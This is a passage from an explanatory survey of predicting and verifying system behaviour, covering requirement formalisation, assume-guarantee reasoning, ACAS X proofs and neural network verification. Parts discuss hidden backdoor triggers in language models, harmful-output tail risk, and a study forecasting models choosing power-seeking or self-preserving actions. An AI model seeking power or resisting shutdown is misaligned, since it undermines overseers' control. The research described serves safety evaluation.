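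Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. When the attacker used a simple secret, the attack's success and the defender's success at recovering the rule rose together. When the secret was cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's result is of limited use against unanticipated behaviour, because the defender needs representative examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and nobody has collected these for a behaviour that is still unknown. The proof also doesn't cover how hard it is to detect that a model has a trigger at all. So it is still an open question whether the accidental trigger regions of ordinarily trained models are hard to find in principle.

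### Conditions nobody modelled

The arguments so far assume a complete description of the system and its surroundings. Leahy and colleagues point out that real surroundings contain "unknown unknowns", which nobody can model. A system may be working somewhere its designers did not have in mind, or the place may have changed since they studied it. The system can cause the change itself, for example if a fleet of heavy robots gradually polishes a warehouse floor until it is slippery.

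A trigger region is a set of inputs, so an engineer has to decide what counts as an input before calculating the region. If a model of a robot includes only distance and speed, the calculated region can't show that the robot crashes when the floor is damp. Neither a faster computer nor a way to solve the halting problem would remove this limitation.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by setting limits on effects instead of listing causes. Water, oil, dust and worn tyres all weaken the warehouse robot's braking. If the threshold is slightly above 3.5 metres, the robot stops in time at any braking strength from 0.8 to 1 metre per second squared. The proof covers all four causes, and others that nobody has thought of, as long as the braking strength stays within that range.

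This is probably the best answer to the argument, but it works only for causes that act through a quantity in the model. A forklift could push the robot from behind without affecting its brakes. Someone also has to choose the figure of 0.8, and that choice again depends on what they expect the floor to be like.

Unknown requirements cause the same difficulty, since even a perfect method would check only the properties that someone had written down.

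### Classes of system that can be solved

An undecidable problem can become decidable when it is restricted to fewer systems. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow notes that the general problem of choosing good tests has no solution, and then considers only program control structures that a finite-state machine can represent. A finite-state machine is a list of states, such as "cruising", "braking" and "stopped", with rules for moving between them. This restriction allowed Chow to propose a method for testing whether the control structure is correct.

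Any complete method of this kind has to assume a limit on the number of states in the actual program. Otherwise the program could contain a hidden counter that makes it fail after handling a million inputs correctly.

*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that if the program under test and the correct program are both known to belong to some finite set, a finite number of tests can establish whether they are equivalent. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the set's size, or about 20 for a set of a million programs. This guarantee depends on the set containing the program under test, and an engineer is likely to leave out programs with unanticipated faults.

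Some hybrid systems are also decidable. In a timed system, the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed, and the software can only reset them or compare them with fixed numbers. A program can decide whether a given timed system can reach an unsafe state. If the software can also pause and resume a clock, the problem becomes undecidable in general. An engineer who adds a seemingly harmless feature like this may therefore lose the guarantee that a tool will always reach an answer.

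### Averages over a large group

A theory may be able to predict the average behaviour of a large group even if it can't follow the individuals. A mean-field model does this by assuming that each member meets typical surroundings. The queueing arithmetic for Waymo's backlog similarly ignored individual cars and used only the overall rates of requests and replies.

The Game of Life shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a fraction *p* of the cells are alive, and treat each of a cell's eight neighbours as alive with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that exactly three neighbours are alive is 56*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵, and the probability that exactly two are alive is 28*p*²(1 − *p*)⁶. Dead cells need three living neighbours to come alive, and living cells need two or three to survive, so the fraction alive at the next step is

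84*p*³(1 − *p*)⁶ + 56*p*⁴(1 − *p*)⁵.

If 30% of the cells are alive at the start, this formula gives 34% after one step and soon settles at about 37%. In Schmickl's simulations, most grids that started at 30% ended up near 2.9%. The formula overestimates the share of living cells by a factor of almost 13 because it assumes that a cell's neighbours are independent, but living cells gather in small patterns.

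Schmickl also considers an equation that ecologists use for animal populations. If *N* is the number of living cells, the change at each step is

*R*(1 − *N*/*C*)*N*,

where *R* is a growth rate and *C* is the population that the surroundings can support. But *C* is the final population, so someone has to run the simulations first to find the number that the equation is supposed to predict.

Mean-field models tend to work when members of a group mix thoroughly or each respond to many others. They are least reliable when neighbours influence each other strongly, and emergent misbehaviour often comes from this kind of influence. For example, a model that treated the cars in a queue as independent would not predict a phantom jam.

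### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A different kind of partial theory exists for language models. It estimates how bad the worst input will be without identifying that input. The theory relies on language models normally picking their words partly at random, so the same request can produce thousands of refusals and one harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it instead picked words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A request that seems safe in a single test may therefore have a small but measurable probability of failure, which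 is a graded measure of risk, like a robot's distance from a wall.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in a test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
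4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the size of the expected deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the plot is close to a straight line.

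Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the queries are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the exponent is about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, while the worst of 1,000 would typically produce it about once in 10,000 attempts.

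Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used a language model to generate 100,000 queries for each substance, and measured how likely four versions of Anthropic's Claude were to produce a particular harmful text in response. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

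The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by at least three orders of magnitude on average. However, many of the probabilities were so small that even a large relative error made little practical difference.

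A second experiment tested whether unusual instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and Jones and colleagues note that behaviour on open-ended prompts might differ.

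They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when users start asking different things. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found forecasting errors even without such a change. They used real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

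One possible cause is a rare kind of input missing from the test set. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model fail, a million test prompts will probably include none, while 10 billion prompts in use will include about 100. The line then describes only the common prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that if a model's scores on common inputs are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common inputs can succeed. This is a statistical version of the problem of unmodelled conditions.

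Their solution is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split the inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the error of the forecast from one to the other. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. It cut the error by a factor of 14 in a simple navigation task, and a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. The models were fairly small, and the training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of input that nobody has collected.

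Measuring the probabilities can also take many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of one. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answer.

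They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This makes trigger regions in language hard to map, because two requests that mean the same thing to a person may carry very different risks, and a safe answer to one is weak evidence about the other. A forecast avoids this difficulty by estimating only how extreme the worst cases are, so it doesn't identify which inputs developers should block.

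### How much weight "general" carries

Rice's theorem, NP-completeness and the hidden triggers all rule out methods that work on every system, but they don't rule out predicting the behaviour of one well-chosen system. Engineers often have some control over which system they build. They can leave out the feature that makes a timed system undecidable, or train a model so that its failures are easier to forecast.

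Unmodelled conditions are the exception. If nobody considered that the floor might be damp, a theory of one robot can fail as easily as a theory of all robots, and no design removes this problem completely. Engineers can write down their assumptions about the floor so that someone else has a chance to notice if they are wrong.

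## Writing requirements and controlling interactions between components

A written requirement or assumption helps people find mistakes only if they all read it the same way. This is why many engineers use formal methods to write them down before trying to prove anything about behaviour. Luckcuck cites a survey of industrial projects in which writing requirements formally was the most common formal technique. Engineers can also use formal notation to record what each component needs from the others, which matters because the unanticipated interactions Rushby describes come from needs that nobody wrote down.

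### From a sentence to a formula

The restricted English that NASA's FRET tool translates into temporal logic is called FRETISH. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe a sentence with five fields:

- the scope, which is the mode of operation in which the requirement applies;
- the condition that brings it into force;
- the component responsible;
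- the timing;
- the response, which is what has to become true.

In a FRET requirement, only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET uses "eventually", which is far too weak for an emergency stop.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET for a robot that helps people put on clothes. One of its requirements is that the robot must stop moving if it loses track of the user. In FRETISH, this is "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". If *L* means that the robot has lost track of the user and *S* means that it is stationary, FRET turns the sentence into

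G((¬*L* ∧ X *L*) → X *S*) ∧ (*L* → *S*).

X means "at the next step", so ¬*L* ∧ X *L* is true only at the step just before the robot loses the user. The first half of the formula requires the robot to be stationary one step later. The second half covers a robot that has already lost the user when it starts up.

This formula applies only at the step when *L* becomes true. If the robot loses the user at step 3 and still hasn't found them at step 4, it must be stationary at step 3 but may move at step 4. Writing "whenever" instead of "upon" gives G(*L* → *S*), which requires the robot to stay stationary for as long as the user is lost. Most readers would probably not notice the difference between the two English sentences. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a simulator, diagrams and written explanations that FRET provides to help users see such differences.

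"Immediately" is also a technical term meaning "at the same step of the model". Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that a real robot arm can stop without delay.

Requirements have to use numbers instead of vague words. "Timely" corrective action became action within 30 seconds, and detecting possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. A specialist supplied such figures from experience with dressing experiments in the laboratory. Missing up to one possible collision in ten may well be too many for a robot that touches people, but anyone can object to the figure because the requirement states it.

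The project began with 146 requirements in ordinary English and ended with 117 distinct ones in FRETISH. Some sentences contained several requirements, and others meant the same thing although they came from different hazards. Clarifying the requirements took about ten hours of discussion with the specialist over ten weeks.

Translating the requirements into FRETISH also lost some of their meaning. One original sentence required the robot to listen for the user's voice while giving spoken feedback, and another required it to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which requires the feedback to stop once the robot detects speech. A robot with its microphone switched off satisfies this requirement because it never detects speech.

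FRETISH also has no way to say "for every" or "there exists", so an engineer can't directly write "every robot has a free charger". To get round this, Farrell and colleagues had to add variables to seven requirements for an inspection rover. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that the industrial partner in an aircraft engine project still found FRET useful because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement.

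### Requirements that no program can meet

A set of requirements is realisable if some program could meet all of them whatever its surroundings do. Suppose the warehouse robot must brake whenever an obstacle is near and drive off whenever a worker calls it. A program can meet both requirements in any run where the two events never coincide. But the robot controls neither the obstacles nor the workers, so no program can meet both in every run.

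Similarly, car systems that may each be safe on their own can conflict with each other. In an example from the CPS Workshop's *Safety Critical Design Process (& ISO 26262)* (2011), the car ahead speeds up to avoid a merging vehicle. Adaptive cruise control then tries to speed up as well, while the collision-avoidance system tries to slow down.

FRET can check realisability automatically. For the dressing robot, it found a conflict between these two requirements:

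- whenever a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot immediately confirms it;
- whenever a spoken command is incomplete, the robot uses more than one means of communication before confirming it.

If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot has to confirm it at once, so there is no earlier step in which it could use the second means of communication. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed changing the first requirement so that the robot uses several means of communication before it confirms an ambiguous or risky command. They ran the check again but did not report the result. The new requirement also has a gap, because a robot that never confirms anything satisfies it.

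The check also found problems at the first step in four of the six categories of requirement, because the requirements didn't specify enough about the robot's starting state. These details are easy to overlook, but proofs often depend on them. For example, the proof of the 3-metre braking rule works only if the robot starts with enough room to stop.

A set of requirements that passes FRET's realisability check may still contain conflicts, because the check ignores the probabilities in a requirement. In the safety category, the solver also crashed on one group of requirements and ran out of time on two others.

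### Drafting formulas with language models

Writing formulas takes time and training, so researchers have tried using language models to write the first draft. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested this on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model found 98.5% of the basic facts that the formulas needed, such as "the sensor has failed". It was much less reliable at combining them, especially when the timing was only implied.

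One of its mistakes was to treat "unless" as "if not" when the requirement meant "until". Suppose a requirement says that a robot shall stay in its dock unless someone calls it. Reading "unless" as "if not" gives G(¬*called* → *docked*), which requires the robot to be back in its dock the moment the call signal ends. The requirement was meant to keep the robot docked only until the first call, and to no longer apply after that.

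In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), general-purpose models were given a few worked examples and then translated 15 requirements. The results were perfect or nearly perfect for 11, but poor for a requirement whose logic depended on people's roles. The paper recommends that a person check formulas of this kind. With only 15 requirements tested, the success rate on similar ones could plausibly be from under a half to over 90%.

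*LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic reasoning. Automated reasoning can find formulas that contradict each other, but the mistaken formula for the docked robot doesn't contradict itself, so someone still has to compare it with what the customer wanted. Translating the formula back into English, or showing the customer a run that it forbids, would probably reveal the mistake faster than asking them to read the logic.

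### Guarantees that depend on each other

Once engineers have precise requirements for each component, they need to work out what the components do together. The standard method is assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes. If component *A* guarantees *p* assuming its environment provides *q*, and component *B* guarantees *q* assuming its environment provides *p*, then under certain technical conditions the two running in parallel (*A* ∥ *B*) guarantee both *p* and *q*.

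Suppose *A* is the warehouse robot's speed controller and *B* is its distance sensor.

- *A* keeps the speed at or below 2 metres per second (*p*), provided that distance readings arrive on time, because it calculates the speed from them.
- *B* delivers a reading at least every half second (*q*), provided that the speed is at or below 2 metres per second, because vibration at higher speeds forces it to repeat measurements.

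This reasoning looks circular, and the rule would be invalid without the technical conditions. For example, if two people each promise to pay a bill provided the other pays, both can keep their promises without paying. The usual solution requires each component to keep its guarantee for one step longer than the other has kept its own. The robot starts at rest with a fresh reading, so both guarantees hold at first. After that, neither guarantee can fail first and they can't fail together, so both hold throughout.

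Apart from the strength of the brakes, these guarantees are just what the proof of the 3-metre rule needs.

Now suppose the engineers install a route planner on the same computer. It normally uses little processing time, but when an aisle is blocked it occupies the processor for 0.4 seconds, which can delay the next reading until 0.9 seconds after the last one. If the robot measures 3.1 metres to the wall just before such a delay, it carries on, and by the next reading it has travelled 1.8 metres and is 1.3 metres from the wall. It needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.2 metres per second.

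The speed never went above the limit, and the planner met its specification. The mistake was in the proof about the sensor, which used a model where the sensor had the processor to itself. Nobody wrote down the assumption, *r*, that the sensor gets enough processing time in every half second. If the sensor's guarantee had listed *r* beside *p*, anyone combining the components would have had to ask which of them provided *r*, and would have found that none did.

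### Finding the missing assumptions

Rushby points out that assume-guarantee reasoning requires some luck or foresight. If different teams develop two components for general use, each team has to make the right assumptions about a component it may never have seen.

One alternative, which he credits to Shankar, is to prove that *A* works in an idealised environment *E*. Engineers then only have to show that a real component *B* does nothing that *E* would not do. They still have to choose *E*, which should ideally be the weakest environment in which *A* works, so that it rules out as few components as possible. If *A* is a finished state machine, a learning algorithm can calculate this environment.

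Early in a project there is usually no finished component to analyse, so Rushby proposes assumption synthesis, in which a person uses a model checker to find the assumptions. The person starts with a very abstract design and no assumptions. The model checker looks for a run that violates the requirement, the person adds an assumption that rules that run out, and the process repeats until the model checker finds no more violations.

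Rushby's example is a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor sends the same input to two identical processors, and a checker compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the pair shuts down. The requirement is that the output is correct whenever the checker raises no alarm. For simplicity, Rushby assumes that the checker never fails.

The process ended with four assumptions:

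1. If both processors are faulty, they give different outputs.
2. If the distributor sends different inputs to two healthy processors, they give different outputs.
3. If the distributor sends the correct input to a faulty processor and a wrong one to a healthy processor, they give different outputs.
4. If both processors receive the same input, it is the correct one.

Even a distributor as simple as a soldered joint between wires can send two different inputs. A bad joint can weaken the voltage, and one processor may read the weak signal as a 1 while the other reads it as a 0.

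The second assumption is easy to miss. Suppose the processors square a number, and the distributor should send 5 to both but sends 3 to one and −3 to the other. Each processor correctly returns 9, the checker detects no difference, and the pair outputs 9 instead of 25.

A model checker that needs a specific calculation could have missed this case. Engineers often use a simple stand-in such as *x* + 1, which always gives different outputs for different inputs. Rushby instead used an SMT solver and left the calculation unspecified. The only constraint was that equal inputs to a healthy processor give equal outputs, so the analysis also covered calculations such as squaring, which can give the same output for different inputs.

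Once engineers know about the second assumption, they can eliminate it by sending the checker both processors' inputs as well as their outputs. The first and third assumptions fail only if two things go wrong at once, which may be unlikely enough to accept. The fourth remains a concern because the pair gives no protection if the distributor sends the same wrong value to both processors.

The same method could have found *r* for the warehouse robot, even if nobody had thought of a route planner. If the model places no limit on when readings arrive, the first counterexample might well be a late reading. If the model fixes readings at one every half second, the model checker can't find that counterexample. Leaving part of a system out of the model therefore helps only if the model still allows that part to do anything.

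### Partitioning

After finding an assumption like *r*, engineers still have to make sure it holds. One way is partitioning, which prevents software components from affecting each other through shared resources.

Older aircraft had separate computers for functions like the autopilot and the flight management system. A faulty autopilot could send the flight management system bad data but could not stop it from calculating. On modern aircraft, many such functions share computers and networks. Partitioning aims to protect each function from faults in the others as if it still had its own equipment.

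On a shared processor, a small supervising program called a separation kernel prevents one component from writing into another's memory or taking all the processing time. On a shared network, extra devices limit when or how often each component can transmit, so a faulty one can't block the others' messages. On the warehouse robot, a kernel could make *r* true by reserving time for the distance sensor in every half second, however busy the route planner was.

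According to Rushby, partitioning also preserves what engineers have already established about a system when someone adds a component. This works only if the new component has no permitted way to interfere. In the earlier example of a car with a lorry close behind it, the rear guard was supposed to send messages to the brake controller, so partitioning would have let them through. Engineers also have to specify which interactions to permit, and on a modern aircraft these settings take up many megabytes.

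Partitioning also can't block interactions through the physical machine (the "plant" in control engineering), such as the one between Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. Hugues and Cancila (2022), in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS*, give the example of a delivery robot that explores an unfamiliar building to find its way. The exploration software may drain the battery before the robot makes the delivery.

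Partitioning alone is enough only for requirements that certain information never flow from one place to another, as in some secure computer systems. Most safety requirements also depend on what components do with the information they are allowed to exchange. Rushby has suggested combining partitioning with other defences, such as runtime monitors, so that proofs about separate components could be combined "reasonably safely". He called this a "crazy idea", and it is only a research proposal.

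### A system goal and its remainder

Another approach starts with the goal of the whole system, such as "no collision", and divides it among the components. The brake's share might be to slow the car at a certain rate on command. As Rushby describes it, Black and Koopman look for component goals *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on such that

system goal ⇔ *g*₁ ∧ *g*₂ ∧ … ∧ *g*ₙ ∧ *X*,

where *X* is whatever the component goals leave out. (This *X* has nothing to do with the "next" operator.) The aim is to make *X* as small as possible.

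*System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (Black and Koopman, 2009) describes monitoring a partly automated vehicle's system goals and the goals of its main subsystems while the vehicle was running. Black and Koopman derived the subsystem goals with a method from their earlier *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies* (2008). Sometimes the vehicle violated a system goal and no subsystem monitor detected it, so meeting the subsystem goals did not guarantee meeting the system goal. But the subsystem monitors did detect some of the violations, and monitoring at both levels revealed safety-related errors that testers might have missed.

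Rushby thinks this approach is based on an "impoverished view" of how local goals combine when components interact. The formula joins the goals with "and", whereas the guarantees of the robot's speed controller and sensor depended on each other. An engineer who wrote only "readings arrive every half second" as the sensor's goal would leave out that this depends on speed and processing time.

The formula also does little to help engineers find *X*. They can always define *X* as "if every component meets its goal, the system meets its goal", but that gives them nothing useful to check. In practice, the experiment seems more useful than the formula, because each time the system goal fails while every component goal holds, engineers have a concrete case they can use to improve the list.

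### Hazard analysis

All these methods need someone to supply the properties. In safety engineering, many of these properties come from hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Rushby sees this as closely related to assumption synthesis, because a hazard is the negation of an assumption. For example, the assumption "the readings arrive on time" excludes the hazard "the readings arrive late".

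The requirements for the dressing robot came partly from studying the errors that people might make while being dressed and partly from studying the robot's behaviour with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. The analysts applied these words to parts of a diagram of the system and asked what could go wrong. For the warehouse robot's brake command, the questions would be:

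- Omission: what if the command never comes?
- Commission: what if it comes when nothing is in the way?
- Early: what if the robot brakes too soon and blocks an aisle?
- Late: what if the command is delayed?
- Value: what if it calls for too little force?

The question about lateness might lead someone to the route planner, but guide words apply only to what is on the diagram. If the diagram shows the robots but not the building's wiring, the analysts could consider every entry and never ask what happens when 20 robots charge at once. They can also answer a question incompletely, as in the case of Qantas Flight 72, where the supplier's list of possible faults did not include repeated spikes.

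Testing with real hardware can reveal further gaps. The debris-collecting robotic arm mentioned earlier had 20 formal requirements, some of which seemed satisfactory in simulation until tests on a physical arm showed the hardware's limitations (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*).

### Patterns that no requirement mentions

People watching a simulation or a test often notice things that nobody told them to look for. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, give the example of a delivery vehicle that follows its route so precisely that it wears a track in the floor or grass. Once someone notices, the engineers can add a requirement to vary the route.

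Harel and colleagues propose tools that would automate some of this noticing. A detector would examine records of events, video or other sensor data and produce short descriptions of behaviour that the specification doesn't require, forbid or explicitly allow. For the warehouse, a useful report would be "all 20 robots returned to their chargers within five minutes of each other". An engineer reading this might check the wiring before the power went off.

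They admit that this would be very difficult. Engineers don't yet have a good formal way to record an unexpected pattern that a person has noticed, and automating the detection seems impossible without some specification of what counts as unexpected. A robot's requirements leave out almost everything it does, and most of that is harmless. A detector might report that the robots turn left more often than right, and someone would have to decide which reports matter. It also couldn't report a pattern until the pattern had occurred in a test or in use.

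### Requirements that are still missing

Rushby mentions a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini to record ignorance when writing requirements. Engineers rate how little they know about each component as low, medium or high, and use rules to combine the ratings. If the result is too high, they can replace a poorly understood component with a simpler one. This directs attention to the weakest parts of the analysis, but people can't rate their ignorance of something that has never occurred to them.

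Learned components make the problem worse. Hugues and Cancila argue that no finite list of requirements fully describes such a component, because its behaviour comes mostly from training data rather than explicit requirements.

Farrell and colleagues' work on an aircraft engine controller shows the value and the limit of these methods. The researchers started with 14 requirements and 20 test cases from their industrial partner, and after discussing the requirements with experts and studying the tests, they had 42 requirements in FRET. The original list had clearly left a good deal unstated, but nobody can show that the new one is complete. Every check compares the list with something else people have written down, such as a model, a test or a table of hazards, and a requirement nobody has thought of is missing from all of them.

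## Proofs about a single controller

Aircraft collision avoidance suits formal proof because hardly anyone disputes the main requirement, that near collisions never happen. Adaptive stress testing found individual encounters in which ACAS X fails to prevent a near collision. A proof can identify every situation in which the system's advice is safe, provided certain assumptions hold.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

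The airliner version of ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It chooses these instructions using an enormous table of scores, which its developers generated with an optimisation program instead of writing rules. The program gave most weight to avoiding near collisions and less to avoiding unnecessary instructions. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation in the table and interpolates between the nearest entries. Nobody can tell whether such a table is safe by reading it.

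Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, analysed a development version of the table with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration. For each instruction, they calculated a safe region, the set of situations in which a pilot who follows the instruction will avoid a near collision. They could not prove that near collisions never happen, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid one.

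Suppose an aircraft is flying level when its pilot receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot responds at once with an upward acceleration of *g*/4, about 8 feet per second squared. After 3.1 seconds the aircraft is climbing at the required rate and has gained 39 feet. After about 5.6 seconds it has gained 100 feet, which is enough vertical separation to avoid a near collision. If another aircraft approaches head-on at the same starting height, with a closing speed of 500 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by about 2,800 feet in that time. Until then they must stay at least 500 feet apart horizontally, so the instruction is safe only if they start at least 3,300 feet apart.

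Jeannin and colleagues derived formulas that do this for any instruction, height difference and closing speed. They wrote each region in two ways and used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove the two equivalent. One formula refers to every future moment, which is convenient for a proof but slow to evaluate. The other describes the region's edges with ordinary inequalities, which a computer can check quickly.

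They then proved that the regions are safe in a hybrid model of an encounter. In each cycle of the model, the system either keeps its current instruction or picks a new one whose safe region contains the other aircraft, and the pilot may fly in any way that follows the instruction. KeYmaera proved that no near collision occurs over any number of cycles. Staying inside a safe region plays the same role in this proof as having enough room to stop in the warehouse robot proof.

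The model makes these assumptions:

- The sensors are perfect.
- Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and the other aircraft also keeps a constant vertical speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within five seconds, or three if the instruction strengthens an earlier one. Until then, the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to *g*/3.

Real encounters often break these assumptions. Jeannin and colleagues argue that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least handle this case.

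### Checking 648 billion table entries

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the real table. The table covers 187 angles and 37 speeds of relative horizontal motion, 101 horizontal distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 states of the advice already given, for a total of 648,591,384,375 combinations. They checked all of them, except for one recently added type of instruction. This was feasible because the safe regions already account for everything that can happen later, so each check needed only arithmetic and no simulation.

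When pilots were assumed to react after three seconds, 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples. At these points the model could not guarantee that the table's advice was safe, but it could guarantee that some other advice was. The remaining 97.7% were "safe or unresolvable". This figure is not a safety score, because it combines points where the advice is safe with points where no advice could guarantee safety. For pilots who react immediately, the share of counterexamples was slightly higher, at 2.4%. Presumably a slower reaction makes some avoidable near collisions unavoidable, so they no longer count as counterexamples.

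In one counterexample, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet higher. It is descending and the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing, each at 50 feet per second, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. If both carry on, they pass through the same height after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 feet apart. The horizontal gap reaches zero about 22 seconds after the start, when they are more than 1,000 feet apart vertically.

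However, the table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining another 155 feet. By the time the aircraft meet, the other has descended 1,111 feet and is only about 66 feet below it. The advice has created a near collision that would not otherwise have happened.

Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of how long the aircraft would take to meet horizontally. The developers were improving that estimate when the study appeared. This is a good reason to do such proofs during development, when the design can still change.

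Because 15 billion counterexamples are too many to read, Jeannin and colleagues proposed sorting them into categories and using them as simulation tests. Many are probably false alarms, because the model requires an instruction to be safe even if the pilot follows it for ever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one a second later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, a longer version of the work, extends the proof to later instructions. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) uses a logic for games, in which a proof can treat some choices as an opponent's.

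The comparison can also miss real problems. Aircraft are almost always between the table's points, where interpolation can produce advice that none of the surrounding points would give. Jeannin and colleagues also left out adjustments that the system makes in flight, for example when the ground is close or when both aircraft have ACAS X. A point that passes the comparison is safe in the model, but the installed system may still be unsafe near that point.

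### Verifying a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives instructions to turn left or right. Its table was also very large, so researchers proposed replacing it with neural networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports that this reduced its size by a factor of 1,000. But a network has no list of entries to check, so engineers need a way to reason about whole ranges of inputs.

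The basic methods are easiest to see in a network with two units:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose *x* can be anything from 0 to 2, and the claim is that *y* is never more than 1.5.

The quickest method is to calculate an interval for each unit. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the intervals puts *y* between −1 and 2, which neither proves nor disproves the claim. The upper bound of 2 is too high because it combines an output of 2 from the first unit, which requires *x* = 2, with an output of 0 from the second, which requires *x* to be at most 1.

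Case splitting removes this problem by fixing whether each unit is on or off:

- If *x* is below 1, the second unit is off, so *y* = *x*, which is below 1.
- If *x* is 1 or more, the second unit is on, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

The claim is therefore true. The proof needed only two cases because the first unit passes *x* through unchanged over the whole range. In general, each additional unit can double the number of cases, since it may be on or off in each existing case.

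Units that stay on or off for the whole range don't need splitting, so they make verification much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes tests from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that fewer units are fixed in this way. The new network computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on the network's structure, not only on the function it computes.

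### Avoiding unnecessary cases

NP-completeness suggests that no tool can avoid this growth for every network, but tools can often avoid it in practice. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, solves the linear parts of the network first and deals with the ReLUs only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, where "complete" means that it always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

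As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the method temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input. To look for a counterexample to the claim about *y*, it might start with *x* = 2, the first unit's output at 2 and the second's at 0. This gives *y* = 2, which would violate the claim. But the second unit's input is 1, so its output should also be 1. Correcting that gives *y* = 1, which doesn't violate the claim, so the solver has to try other values. It splits a unit into cases only if such corrections don't settle whether the claim holds.

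Another method is to replace each ReLU with a sloping line. For any slope *a* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at least *az*. It follows that

*y* ≤ *x* − *a*(*x* − 1),

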